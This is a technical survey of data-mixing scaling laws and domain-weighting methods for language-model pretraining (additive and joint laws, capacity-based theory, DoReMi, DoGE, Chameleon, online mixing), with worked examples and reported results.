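| BiMix | h_i, D | 5 | Yes, on D |
| Additive | h, N, D | 5 + 2K | No |
| Joint | h, N, D | 5 + 4K | Yes, on N and D |

Shukor and colleagues saw such shifts when they fitted the joint law to models trained on text and images together. The best share of documents that interleave text with images fell as D grew, and larger models did better with more plain text. But mixtures from the additive law performed about as well as those from the joint law, so they consider the additive law more practical. Later laws, from 2026, build in a dependence on scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* treats training as dividing a limited number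 of parameters among domains in a way that changes as the model grows. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* uses a similar idea, and the mixture it predicted for a larger model beat the one that was best for a smaller model.

### How many runs a law needs

Laws that let every training domain affect every target domain need at least one constant for each pair, so the number of constants grows with the square of the number of domains. With eight domains, the exponential law has 80 constants in all, the additive law 168 and the joint law 296. With the 24 web topics of the Olmix study, the additive law would have 1,272, while BiMix, which ignores pairs, would have 120.

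The number of runs needed grows more slowly than the total number of constants, because each run can measure a model's loss on all K domains. Each run adds one observation to every domain's fit, so the number of runs only has to grow with the number of constants per domain, which is proportional to K. Shukor and colleagues tested this by fitting their laws to random subsets of their mixtures. About 10 mixtures were enough with three or four domains, and about 20 with six or eight. With very few mixtures, the additive law predicted slightly better than the joint law because it has fewer constants to estimate. Ye and colleagues also found that the required number of runs grew much more slowly than the number of constants. They attribute this to most domains having little effect on one another, which leaves most of the t_ij close to zero.

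Researchers can measure the loss at many values of D in a single run if they keep the learning rate constant. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment the algorithm makes after each batch, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. If it stays constant, a checkpoint saved halfway through is the same model that a run of half the length would have produced. Shukor and colleagues used this method for most of their experiments. They then checked it on four Pile domains with a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve, which is more common. No domain's share of the best mixture changed by more than two percentage points.

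Fitting so many constants is hard because the error has many local minima where an ordinary optimiser gets stuck. Shukor and colleagues used basin-hopping, an algorithm that repeatedly jumps away from the solution it has found and optimises again from the new point.

Which mixtures the runs use matters as well as how many runs there are. Shukor and colleagues spread their mixtures evenly over the simplex but kept every domain above a minimum share, such as 0.1. Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures around the natural one, some nearly uniform and some concentrated on a few domains. They also found that many short runs gave better predictions than a few long ones for the same computation, as when they compared 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each with 128 models trained on 0.8 billion. With 100 domains, each a single website, they used a thousand runs.

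*LinMix* (2026) analyses mathematically which mixtures to use for small training runs, assuming that a run's expected outcome is linear in its mixture. The ideal design under this assumption trains each small model on a single domain, which measures every domain's contribution separately and equally well. In practice, limits on each domain's share of the budget rule out single-domain mixtures. A linear law also cannot show whether a blend is better than its individual domains, so this design suits only problems where domains interact weakly.

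### From small models to large ones

For language models, Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws to SlimPajama runs with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 4 to 46 billion tokens. They then tested the predictions on 3-billion-parameter models trained on four different mixtures with up to 100 billion tokens, and on one 7-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens.

For the three-billion-parameter models, the additive law's mean relative error was 0.31% on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and 4.45% on Wikipedia, with an average of 1.4% over the seven domains. The joint law averaged 1.3%. Its error on Wikipedia was lower, at 2.09%, but it did worse than the additive law on five of the seven domains, including GitHub, where the error was 2.51% instead of 1.17%. The joint law includes the additive law as a special case, so it can always fit the small runs at least as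 well, but this advantage did not reliably carry over to larger models.

The same laws worked for other kinds of data. For models that process text and images in a single network, the researchers fitted the laws to runs of 106 to 932 million parameters on three domains: text, captioned images and interleaved documents. The laws then predicted loss at eight billion parameters with errors between 0.3% and 1.2%. For vision models trained on four kinds of captioned image, the researchers fitted the laws to models of at most 531 million parameters and predicted loss at 1.1 billion. The errors were between 0.6% and 2% for three of the four domains, but about 6% under both laws for images with machine-written captions.

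These percentages only indirectly measure how well a law chooses a mixture. A law that overestimates the loss by 4% for every mixture still finds the best one, but a 1% error that varies from mixture to mixture could hide the 0.3% gap in the code example. Training a model on the predicted mixture is a more direct test. Shukor and colleagues did this for all three kinds of model, and the predicted mixtures beat equal shares each time. For the multimodal models, the predicted mixtures also beat mixtures from earlier work and a set of random ones.

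For the seven-billion-parameter language model, such a mixture was far from the defaults. The target was the unweighted average loss over SlimPajama's seven domains, so matching it would have given each domain a 14.3% share. The additive law gave C4 25%, Stack Exchange 18% and Wikipedia 17%, but GitHub only 8%. The two web domains, C4 and Common Crawl, together received 37%, compared with 79% in the natural mixture.

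Shukor and colleagues used a law fitted to four Pile domains to calculate the best training mixture for many targets. The best mixture always differed from the target, except when the target was a single domain. This agrees with the theorem of Medvedev and colleagues that matching the target is almost never optimal for independent domains.

Fitting the laws took about four times as much computation as training the seven-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens. Training on 6 trillion tokens, the budget planned for Olmo 3, would take 40 times as much computation as that run, so the same search would add only about 10%. Shukor and colleagues also used up to 60 mixtures for each model size, far more than the 10 to 20 they later found sufficient.

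They also compared their formula with the earlier ones on models of 200 million parameters and four Pile domains, fitting each law to 25 mixtures and testing it on 59 others. The average error was 0.17% for the additive law, about 0.3% for the exponential law and 1.1% for linear regression. In a similar test across several token counts, the errors were 0.19% for the additive law and 1.2% for BiMix. The comparison disadvantages RegMix, which normally uses hundreds of runs and decision trees. In a later comparison on 17 domains, in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, the additive law was also more accurate than the other three.

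### Where the formulas stop working

All these laws assume that the mixture stays the same throughout training, but developers often change it, for instance by finishing with more code. As a first step towards this case, Ye and colleagues continued training an existing 70-million-parameter model on blends of the Pile and Python code. Fitted to four blends, the two-domain exponential law correctly predicted how much Python they could add before the loss on the Pile rose above its starting value. They suggest treating a changing mixture as a series of such stages, but did not test a longer series.

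Like the Chinchilla law, these laws assume that every token is new. The additive law predicts the same loss for a domain with a 10% share whether the developer has enough text to fill that share or has to repeat a small dataset many times. Developers often want to use more of a small, high-quality domain, so *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) adds repetition to the formula.

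The formulas are smooth, so they never predict a sudden jump in loss from a small change in the mixture. This is reasonable for an average over many tokens in the middle of the simplex, where most of the runs lie. Near the edges there are few runs to test the predictions, which depend largely on the formula's shape. BiMix predicts an infinite loss for any domain with a share of zero. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws in h for this reason, since a model that has never trained on a domain still predicts its text moderately well from what it learned elsewhere. The additive law can also produce extreme mixtures. For one target from outside the training data, it put the best share of Wikipedia at zero, and Shukor and colleagues raised it to 1% by hand.

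The additive law also cannot be right for unlimited data. Its mixture term does not shrink as D grows, so it predicts the same loss gap between two mixtures at every budget. But with unlimited data no mixture can beat h = w, and the additive law usually puts the best mixture somewhere else. The joint law has the same problem, because only its data penalty disappears as D grows. Both laws describe the budgets at which researchers have tested them, up to a few hundred billion tokens, but the advantage they predict for a mismatched mixture must eventually fade.

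## Why do domains affect each other's loss?

Data mixing laws use fitted constants to describe how domains interact, but they don't explain why. If a run always contains the same number of code tokens, it isn't obvious why the model's loss on code should depend on the rest of the data. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng attribute the effect to limited capacity. A model has room for a limited number of skills, so learning skills from one domain leaves less room for skills from another. Other theories focus on the fact that data from one domain can also teach a model something it needs in another.

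### Competition for capacity

Dai and Zheng start from a theory of ordinary scaling laws that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. It treats the content of a domain as a list of separate skills, ordered from the most common to the rarest. The frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(1+b)), where b is a positive constant. The model either learns a skill or doesn't, and a missing skill adds a fixed amount c to the loss whenever the text calls for it. A share x^(−b) of the text calls for skills beyond the first x, so a model that has learned the x most common skills has an excess loss of

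c × x^(−b)

If the number of skills a model can learn is proportional to its number of parameters, N, the loss falls as a power of N. This reproduces the model-size term in the Chinchilla law.

With K domains, each has its own exponent b_i and cost c_i. Dai and Zheng assume that all domains share the H most common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, and that each domain's rarer skills occur in no other domain. They call this a shared head and disjoint tails. The model has room for N skills, more than enough for the shared ones, which take up room only once. Training divides the remaining room among the tails. If x_i is the number of skills the model learns from domain i, including the shared ones, the allocation problem is to choose x_1, ..., x_K so as to

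minimise h_1 c_1 x_1^(−b_1) + ... + h_K c_K x_K^(−b_K)

subject to (x_1 − H) + ... + (x_K − H) ≤ N − H, with every x_i at least H.

The optimal model keeps the skills that lower the training loss most, whichever domain they come from. The rarest skill it keeps from each domain lowers the training loss by the same amount.

As an invented example, suppose a model has room for 100 skills, every b_i and c_i equals 1, and the shared skills are few enough to ignore. The number of skills the model learns from each domain is then proportional to the square root of that domain's share of the data. If the data is 20% code and 80% web text, the model learns 33 code skills and 67 web skills, and the excess loss on code is 1/33, or 0.030. If the web text is replaced with a domain in which each missing skill adds four times as much loss, the model learns 80 skills from that domain and only 20 from code,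 and the excess loss on code rises to 0.050. If the web text is instead replaced with two domains that each make up 40% of the data, have different rare skills and have c_i equal to 1, the model learns 26 code skills and the excess loss on code is 0.038. BiMix would predict the same loss on code in all three cases, because code's share is always 20%.

### Why the best mixture differs from the target

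If capacity were all that mattered, the best training mixture would equal the target mixture. The capacity part of the target loss is

w_1 c_1 x_1^(−b_1) + ... + w_K c_K x_K^(−b_K)

Training minimises the same sum with w in place of h. If h = w, training finds the division of capacity that gives the lowest target loss, so no other mixture can do better.

In the history exam, the best timetable for a 90/10 target was 75/25. The arithmetic is the same for a model, but the best training mixture is 90/10. A model with room for 100 skills that trains on this mixture splits its skills 75/25 and has a loss of 0.016. The student had to plan that split, whereas the model reaches it by minimising its training loss. If the model trained on a 75/25 mixture instead, it would split its skills about 63/37 and its loss on the 90/10 target would be 0.017.

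Experiments usually find a best mixture that differs from the target, so Dai and Zheng add the effect of limited data. A model with room for a skill must still see it often enough to learn it. The k-th skill of domain i comes up in proportion to D h_i k^(−(1+b_i)), so a run teaches skills up to a rank of roughly (D h_i)^(1/(1+b_i)). The share of text that calls for rarer skills than that is proportional to (D h_i)^(−a_i), where a_i = b_i/(1+b_i). The full law is

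L_i(N, D, h) = c_i x_i(N, h)^(−b_i) + A_i (D h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

Here x_i(N, h) solves the allocation problem, A_i sets the size of the data term, and E_i is a floor. Dai and Zheng derive the law from a linear regression model trained on each example once. They call the second term noise, partly because random errors in the training labels contribute to it.

The data term depends only on the domain's own tokens, so by itself it leads to the allocation rule for independent domains, which shifts weight towards domains that are harder to learn (those with a larger A_i or a smaller a_i). Suppose two domains have equal target weights and a_i = 1/2, but A_i is twice as large for the second. The data term alone is lowest when about 39% of the tokens come from the first domain and 61% from the second, while the capacity term alone is lowest at 50/50. The best mixture lies between these two.

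The best mixture depends on scale. Training the same model on more tokens shrinks the data term and moves the best mixture back towards w. A larger model trained on the same number of tokens has a smaller capacity term, so its best mixture is further from w. With unlimited data, only the capacity term remains and h = w is best. The additive and joint laws do not reproduce this limit.

The law also implies that adding web text never lowers the loss on code. Raising code's own share reduces both terms, so the best mixture for a pure-code target is pure code, as it is under the exponential law. Domains can help each other only through the shared skills, and the theory assumes the model learns these almost perfectly under any mixture, so it explains interference much better than transfer.

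### How well the law fits

Dai and Zheng compared the laws on the same 64 models, each with a billion parameters, that RegMix had tested its predictions on for 17 Pile domains. They fitted each law to some of the mixtures and used it to predict the losses for the others.

| Law | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error | Constants for 17 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and data terms | 1.5% | 0.034 | 85 |
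| Capacity term only | 2.1% | 0.051 | 51 |
| Additive | 2.2% | 0.052 | 595 |
| BiMix | 3.0% | 0.144 | 34 |
| RegMix | 6.5% | 0.136 | 289 |
| Exponential | 7.0% | 0.059 | 323 |

All 64 models have the same N and D, so the additive law and BiMix need fewer constants here than in their full forms. The count for RegMix is K², but it means little because the fit used decision trees.

The two-term law is the most accurate by both relative and absolute error, but the ranking of the other laws depends on the measure. The exponential law has the largest relative error but an absolute error close to the additive law's, probably because its mistakes are concentrated in domains where the loss is low. Laws with few constants also have an advantage in this test. The additive law has 35 constants per domain, fitted to fewer than 64 observed losses.

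The version with only the capacity term fits slightly better than the additive law, but its best mixture always equals the target. A law can therefore predict losses well and still be useless for choosing a mixture. Dai and Zheng tested this by training new models on the best mixture under each law. They tested a 200-million-parameter model on four domains, models of 122 and 310 million parameters on the seven domains of SlimPajama, and the 17 Pile domains with web pages as the only target. The mixture from the two-term law gave the lowest loss in all four tests.

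The law can also extrapolate from runs at a single scale. D appears only in the product D h_i, so doubling a domain's share has the same effect on the data term as doubling D, and runs with different mixtures therefore contain information about other budgets. N affects the law only through the allocation problem. To predict the best mixture at a new scale, Dai and Zheng kept the fitted constants and changed N and D.

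The researchers tested twice whether a law fitted to small runs could predict the best mixture for a larger one. With four domains, they fitted the law to models with 200 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, then calculated the best mixture for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. At that larger scale, a model trained on this mixture reached a lower loss than models trained on the mixture calculated for the small scale or the one from the additive law. With seven domains, they went from 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens to a billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. The predicted mixture again beat the small-scale one. It also did as well as the mixture from an additive law that Shukor and colleagues had fitted to many runs, including some at the target scale, which took much more compute. But the increases in scale were modest, at most eightfold in parameters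 and threefold in tokens, so these tests are weak evidence about a run of several trillion tokens.

The mathematical derivation supports the law less than these tests do. It assumes a model so large for its data that the capacity term is much smaller than the data term, so competition for capacity hardly matters in the cases it covers. It also links the two exponents so that the data exponent a_i is smaller than the size exponent b_i, but Qin and colleagues found the reverse on the Olmo 3 data. The fitted law avoids this conflict because it treats a_i and b_i as separate constants.

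Another limitation is that the predicted loss is infinite for a domain with no training data, as it is under BiMix. Dai and Zheng had to exclude observations with a share of zero when they fitted such laws, and they leave unseen domains for future work.

### What if rare skills overlap?

Real domains share rare skills, and SlimPajama's two web domains must have a lot in common. Dai and Zheng argue that this overlap matters less than one might expect, because changing the mixture affects shared skills less than unique ones. If a skill occurs once per million tokens in both code and forum posts, it appears equally often in the training data however the developer divides the budget between those two domains, so the model's chance of learning it stays the same. A skill that occurs only in code appears twice as often when code's share doubles. Shared skills therefore add a nearly constant amount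 to the loss, which the floor E_i can absorb.

They checked this argument by generating synthetic losses from a version of the theory in which a random fraction of the tail skills belonged to several domains, then fitting the law that assumes no overlap. The error stayed low and roughly constant up to an overlap of 40%, with or without random noise in the losses.

The test shows that the fit tolerates overlap spread at random among the domains. Overlap in real text is more structured. GitHub code and Stack Exchange answers both draw on programming skills that novels don't, so replacing novels with Stack Exchange makes those skills more frequent and should lower the loss on GitHub. A constant can't represent this effect, because the effect depends on the mixture. Dai and Zheng acknowledge that modelling the overlap explicitly might improve the predictions for closely related domains.

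### Can mixing change how fast the loss falls?

Overlap raises the possibility that a good mixture does more than lower the loss at a given budget. With a fixed mixture, the loss above the floor often follows

C(h) / D^β

A smaller C(h) gives the same percentage gain at every budget, as in the exam, but the gain from a larger β grows with D. For example, if β rises from 0.4 to 0.5, halving the excess loss takes 4 times as much data instead of 5.7 times.

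Hashimoto (2021), in *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources*, fitted a law for varying compositions well before the work on language-model mixtures. The formula approximates the error with a rational function (a ratio of polynomials) of the composition, and takes only a few training runs to fit. The error on the exam, (0.9/h_1 + 0.1/h_2)/D, is a simple example where the shares affect only the numerator. Wu and colleagues note that in Hashimoto's model, too, the mixture changes the constant but not the exponent.

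Hashimoto reports that his predictions explained about 90% of the variation in performance on two standard supervised learning tasks, at data sizes well beyond those used in the fit. They explained about 83% for machine translation and question answering, where many alternative methods did worse than random guessing. According to *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), the loss in these experiments always fell as the amount of data grew, even when the mixture matched the test data poorly.

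Other researchers let the exponent vary. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023) lets both the slope and the constant depend on the mixture, because sources of different quality often have very different exponents. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), give each pair of training domain and benchmark its own data exponent. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) studies such shifts in particle physics.

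A change in the measured slope is only weak evidence of a change in the exponent. If two domains improve at different fixed rates, their combined loss over a limited range of budgets looks like a single power law with an exponent between the two. Changing the domains' shares of the training data changes the balance between them, and therefore the slope, even though neither exponent changes. To find out whether the long-run rate can change, theorists have studied regression models they can solve.

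### When two datasets improve faster than either

In such a model, inputs vary along many independent directions, which represent skills. In domain i, the variance of the k-th direction is proportional to k^(−(1+b_i)). Spectral decay is how fast these variances shrink as k grows, so a domain with a small b_i has slow decay and more variation in its rare directions.

*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) shows that a model trained on a mixture of two domains learns at the rate of the domain with slower decay. A simulation with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 confirmed this. The result concerns the error over the whole mixture, so the slow domain is part of the test. Wu and colleagues instead test the model on a single target domain and ask whether an auxiliary domain can help.

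They assume that one underlying function produces the labels in both domains. There are D_1 examples from the target and D_2 = D_1^g from the auxiliary domain, so the exponent g sets how fast the auxiliary data grows relative to the target data. An example gives information about a direction in proportion to its domain's variance there, and an error in a direction adds to the target loss in proportion to the target's variance there. Estimating direction k therefore adds about 1/(D_1 + D_2 k^δ) to the target loss, where δ = b_1 − b_2. If the auxiliary domain's variance decays more slowly, δ is positive and auxiliary examples become more valuable as the directions get rarer.

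Suppose a method estimates the first m directions and ignores the rest. Its loss is about

m^(−2s) + the sum over k from 1 to m of 1/(D_1 + D_2 k^δ)

The constant s measures how little the function depends on the rare directions. Wu and colleagues prove that choosing the best m gives the fastest rate that any method can guarantee. That rate is faster than either dataset achieves alone if and only if

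δ > 1 and 1 − δ/(1+2s) < g < 1

In one set of their simulations the decay constants are b_1 = 2.2 and b_2 = 0.2, which gives δ = 2, and s is 1.7. Suppose also that D_1 is a million and g is 0.8, so that there are about 63,000 auxiliary examples. The target data is the more informative dataset for the first three directions, and the auxiliary data for all later ones. Ignoring constant factors, the results are:

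| Training data | Loss | Rate at which the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 23 in a million | D_1^(−0.77) |
| Auxiliary only | 16 in a million | D_1^(−0.80) |
| Both | 4 in a million | D_1^(−0.90) |

When the spectrum decays fast enough (δ > 1), the error from estimating direction k with auxiliary data shrinks so quickly with k that all the later, rarer directions together add about as much error as the first few. If δ is 1 or less, the last directions contribute most of the error, and the combined rate is just the better of the two separate rates.

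The condition on dataset size ensures both datasets matter. In this example, g must exceed 0.55, because a smaller auxiliary dataset only improves directions that the target data already covers well. Once g reaches 1, the auxiliary data alone gives the same rate, and the target data can only improve the constant.

A fixed mixture corresponds to g = 1, because both datasets grow in proportion to D. So no fixed mixture of these two domains can improve at a faster rate than the better domain alone, and every fixed mixture that contains both has the same exponent. This agrees with Hashimoto. The faster rate requires the auxiliary share to shrink as the run grows. In the example, the auxiliary share is about 6% at a million target examples and 4% at ten million.

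Auxiliary data can be more useful than target data even when combining the two doesn't give a faster rate. With equal numbers of examples and a positive δ, training on the auxiliary domain alone gives a faster rate on the target than training on the target's own data, because the auxiliary data covers the rare directions better. Wu and colleagues call this a case of positive distribution shift.

Ridge regression, a standard method that pools the data and penalises large coefficients, reaches the faster combined rate whenever one exists, without knowing the spectra in advance. In simulations with normally distributed inputs, its error followed the predicted rates. The formula for its error was also accurate on features from real photographs, though the labels were artificial.

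The theory assumes that both domains have the same underlying function. Wu and colleagues note from earlier work on ridge regression that when the labels follow different objectives, mixing can slow the improvement at large dataset sizes. Wu and colleagues also assume that the auxiliary domain varies along the same rare directions as the target, only more strongly, whereas Dai and Zheng assume that it does not vary along them at all. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for text. The regression theory also does not limit model size, so it leaves out the competition for capacity that drives Dai and Zheng's law.

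Wu and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model of 81.5 million parameters. The target was Stack Exchange, and the auxiliary data was a fixed blend of the other six SlimPajama domains. Both datasets started at about 4 million tokens, and the target grew to about 21 million. With g = 1.25, the loss on Stack Exchange fell faster for the model trained on both datasets than for models trained on either one alone. With g = 0.75 or 1.75, there was no noticeable advantage.

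As in the theory, mixing improved the rate only when the auxiliary data grew at a suitable pace. But the improvement appeared at 1.25, outside the range the theorem allows, and Wu and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement. The target data also grew only fivefold, which is too little to tell a better exponent from a better constant with much confidence. Token frequencies fit the theory better. Tokens that are rare on Stack Exchange were relatively more common in the auxiliary data, which roughly corresponds to slower spectral decay. Mixing two datasets with very similar token frequencies did not improve the rate.

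## How can domain weights be set without fitting a law?

Fitting a data mixing law takes dozens or hundreds of training runs, while a rule based on the size of each domain needs none. Some methods derive the weights from one or two small training runs, and others adjust them while the large model trains. Most of these methods beat a default mixture in the papers that introduced them. Later tests that compared them with equal weights for every domain found smaller gains, and often none.

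### Rules based on size

Temperature sampling gives mixtures between the natural and uniform ones. If domain i holds T_i tokens, its weight is

h_i proportional to T_i^(1/τ)

A temperature τ of 1 gives the natural mixture, and a very high temperature gives nearly equal shares. For Olmo 3's three main sources, the natural mixture is 88% web text, 11% academic documents and 1% code. A temperature of 2 gives 68%, 23% and 9%. In their survey, Chen and colleagues list multilingual models with temperatures from 1.43 to 3.33, which give rare languages more weight.

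The allocation rule for independent domains has the same form, with h_i proportional to w_i^(1/(1+a)). A temperature of 1 + a is therefore the best choice for equally hard, independent domains whose target weights equal their natural shares. Qin and colleagues fitted an exponent of a = 0.435, which gives a temperature of about 1.4. A higher temperature makes sense if rare domains matter more than in proportion to their natural shares.

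UniMax, another rule in the survey, gives every domain an equal share but limits the number of passes the run makes over each one. With a limit of five passes and a budget of 6 trillion tokens, Olmo 3's code would supply 0.7 trillion tokens, and web text and academic documents would each supply 2.7 trillion.

These rules give two domains of the same size the same weight, whatever they contain. Methods that use the text itself need to run a model on it.

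### DoReMi: more weight where a small model lags

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, proposed the method that most later work uses as a comparison. It has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy model, from scratch. After each batch, compare its loss on each domain with the reference model's loss, and raise the weights of the domains where it lags most.
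3. Average the weights over the whole of the proxy's training.
4. Train the large model on the averaged mixture.

The gap between the proxy's loss and the reference model's loss is the excess loss. Step 2 looks for the model that solves

min over models, max over h, of h_1 (L_1 − L_1^ref) + ... + h_K (L_K − L_K^ref)

For a given model, this sum is largest when all the weight is on the domain with the highest excess loss. The method therefore shifts weight towards the proxy's worst domain while training reduces the loss there, which is why Xie and colleagues call it minimax optimisation.

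The algorithm calculates the excess loss for each token, replaces negative values with zero and averages the results over the domain's tokens. If s_i is this average, the update is

h_i′ = h_i × exp(η s_i)

h_i = (1 − c) × h_i′ / (h_1′ + ... + h_K′) + c/K

Xie and colleagues set the step size η to 1 and the smoothing constant c to 0.001. Smoothing gives every domain a small minimum weight. Without it, a weight could shrink almost to zero and take a very long time to recover.

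As an invented example, suppose that three domains start with equal weights and that the proxy is worse than the reference model on every token:

| | Web text | Books | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy's loss | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Reference model's loss | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Excess loss | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Exponential of the excess loss | 1.649 | 1.105 | 1.221 |
| New weight | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.7% |

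Each new weight is its domain's exponential divided by the sum of all three, 3.975. Smoothing changes the weights by less than a hundredth of a percentage point here. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, web text would have more than 90% of the weight. In a real run, the extra weight speeds up learning on web text, so its excess loss falls and other domains catch up.

Books have the highest loss in the example but gain the least, because the reference model also finds them hard to predict. Code has the lowest loss and also gains little. The method favours domains on which a model of this size can still improve. Xie and colleagues also ran the method with only the proxy's loss, which favours hard domains, and with only the reference model's loss, which favours easy ones. Both produced worse mixtures than the excess loss did.

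In the main experiment, two models of 280 million parameters were used to set the weights for a model of eight billion parameters trained on the Pile. The two small runs took 8% as much computation as the large one. The large model took 75,000 steps to reach the final accuracy of a model trained on the Pile's default mixture for 200,000 steps. By the end of training, the large model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on average over five language tasks, mostly question answering. Its perplexity was lower on all 22 domains, including those given less weight than in the default mixture.

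In the new mixture, the share of Pile-CC web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Much of the gain may come from using more web text, as it did for RegMix on the same data. A one-billion-parameter proxy improved the large model less than the 280-million-parameter proxy did, and it increased the share of a different web collection the most.

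A second experiment used the dataset of GLaM, a Google language model whose developers had tuned the domain weights on the same tasks that Xie and colleagues used for evaluation. DoReMi started from equal shares and did not use these tasks. After one round, its weights did no better than equal shares. Xie and colleagues then trained a new reference model on those weights and repeated the procedure. The second round's weights performed as well as the tuned ones and were similar to them, with 51% filtered web pages against 42% in the tuned weights, and 17% books against 20%.

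### DoGE: more weight where gradients agree

*DoGE* (Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2023) uses gradients to estimate whether training on one domain helps another, which DoReMi does not measure. The gradient g_j has one number for each parameter, which shows how the loss on domain j would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, so if the gradients of two domains point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other.

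For a small training step with weights h, the total loss over all domains falls by an amount proportional to h_1 s_1 + ... + h_K s_K, where

s_j = g_j · (g_1 + g_2 + ... + g_K)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The score s_j is therefore high when a domain's gradient agrees with the others, and also when its own gradient is large because the model has not yet learned that domain well. The weights are then updated as in DoReMi, by multiplying each one by an exponential of its domain's score and rescaling them all to sum to one.

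Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradients are (2, 1) for web text, (1, 2) for books and (−1, 1) for code. The gradients add up to (2, 4). The scores are 2×2 + 1×4 = 8 for web text, 1×2 + 2×4 = 10 for books and −1×2 + 1×4 = 2 for code. If the algorithm multiplies the scores by 0.1 before taking exponentials, equal weights become 36%, 44% and 20%. Code scores lowest because its gradient partly opposes web text's.

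DoGE needs one small training run instead of DoReMi's two. Fan and colleagues average the domain weights over that run and use the result to train the large model. They tested DoGE on SlimPajama with a proxy of 82 million parameters and a main model of 684 million. With equal target weights, the average loss corresponded to a perplexity of 16.5 for the uniform mixture and 15.8 for DoGE. DoReMi reached 17.2 when its small models trained for 10,000 steps, as DoGE's did, and 16.1 when they trained for 50,000.

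The method can also target a domain absent from the training mixture, by replacing the sum of gradients with that domain's gradient. Fan and colleagues left out each SlimPajama domain in turn. In all seven cases, the resulting weights gave a lower perplexity on the missing domain than equal shares of the other six. When GitHub was left out, the method raised the weight of Stack Exchange, which contains a lot of code, and perplexity on GitHub fell from 6.7 to 5.1.

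### Chameleon: more weight for typical domains

*CHAMELEON* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) sets the domain weights without optimising them during the proxy model's training. It briefly trains this small model on equal shares of the domains, then runs a few thousand samples from each domain through it. For each sample it records an embedding, a list of numbers from one of the model's internal layers that represents the text. The average over domain i's samples is that domain's embedding, x_i.

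The next step builds a K-by-K table Ω, whose entry for domains i and j is the product x_i · x_j and so measures how similar they are. The leverage score of domain i is

S_i = the i-th diagonal entry of Ω (Ω + KλI)^(−1)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. A score near 1 means that no combination of the other domains' embeddings comes close to this domain's embedding. A low score means that the others can reproduce it easily. Chameleon gives more weight to domains with low scores, on the argument that they contain the most general knowledge:

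h_i proportional to exp(1/(τ S_i))

In this formula τ is a temperature, which Xie, Tonin and Cevher usually set between 5 and 10. For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on specialised data), they use the leverage score itself instead of its inverse, because distinctive domains matter more there.

Suppose two web collections have identical embeddings and code has an unrelated one. If λ is tiny, code scores 1 and each web collection scores 1/2, because the two share one direction. With τ = 1, the weights are 16% for code and 42% for each web collection. If the developer instead merged the web collections into one domain, both domains would score 1 and receive 50%. Web text's share would fall from 84% to 50% although the data was the same. The method therefore depends heavily on how the developer divides the data. It also uses no losses, so it can't distinguish a domain that is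 typical because it is useful from one that is typical because it contains a lot of repetitive web text.

Chameleon needs less compute than DoReMi or DoGE. On SlimPajama, finding its weights took 0.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 7.4 for DoReMi, 6.3 for DoGE and 56 for training the main model of 684 million parameters. DoGE trains only one model, but it took almost as long as DoReMi because calculating a separate gradient for each of the seven domains made every step about 1.7 times as long. For a new dataset, Chameleon can reuse the old proxy and only has to compute new embeddings.

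### Adjusting the weights during the run

DoReMi, DoGE and Chameleon each set one mixture and keep it for the whole main run. Other methods update the weights as the main model learns.

Online Data Mixing, from Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, treats the choice of domain as a bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each domain is a machine, and the payout is the training loss on a batch from it, so domains with high loss receive more weight. The algorithm divides each payout by the domain's current share, which compensates for sampling some domains rarely, and keeps a moving average R_i of the results. The weights are

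h_i = (1 − Kε) × exp(ε R_i) / (exp(ε R_1) + ... + exp(ε R_K)) + ε

The last term guarantees every domain a share of at least ε, and ε shrinks as training goes on. The method needs no extra training runs, because every training step already calculates the loss. Albalak and colleagues put the added time at 0.000007%.

The models had one billion parameters, were trained on 50 billion tokens from the Pile, and were judged by average perplexity over its 22 domains. The online method reached the final perplexity of the Pile's default mixture in 30% fewer steps, and that of a DoReMi mixture in 19% fewer. On MMLU, the model trained with the online method scored 28.4% and the one trained on the default mixture scored 27.5%, both close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

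Raw loss is a questionable signal because some text stays unpredictable however much of it a model is trained on, which is why DoReMi subtracts the reference model's loss. The shrinking ε limits how much using raw loss distorts the mixture. After 1,000 steps with 22 domains, ε is about 0.012, and a domain with a loss of 4 receives about twice the weight of one with a loss of 1 if they start with equal shares. After 100,000 steps, ε is about 0.0012 and the difference is only 8%. The formula therefore pushes the mixture towards equal shares late in training, and Albalak and colleagues observed that it ended up closer to uniform than the default mixture. The average over the 22 domains gives each the same target weight, so a uniform mixture might have done as well, but they did not test one.

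Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the rate of improvement instead. According to *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), ADO sets the weights from the current losses and a score that predicts how much the loss on a domain would change with more data from that domain. A domain with a high loss that has stopped falling should then get less weight than in Online Data Mixing. Like DoReMi, ADO does not account for effects between domains.

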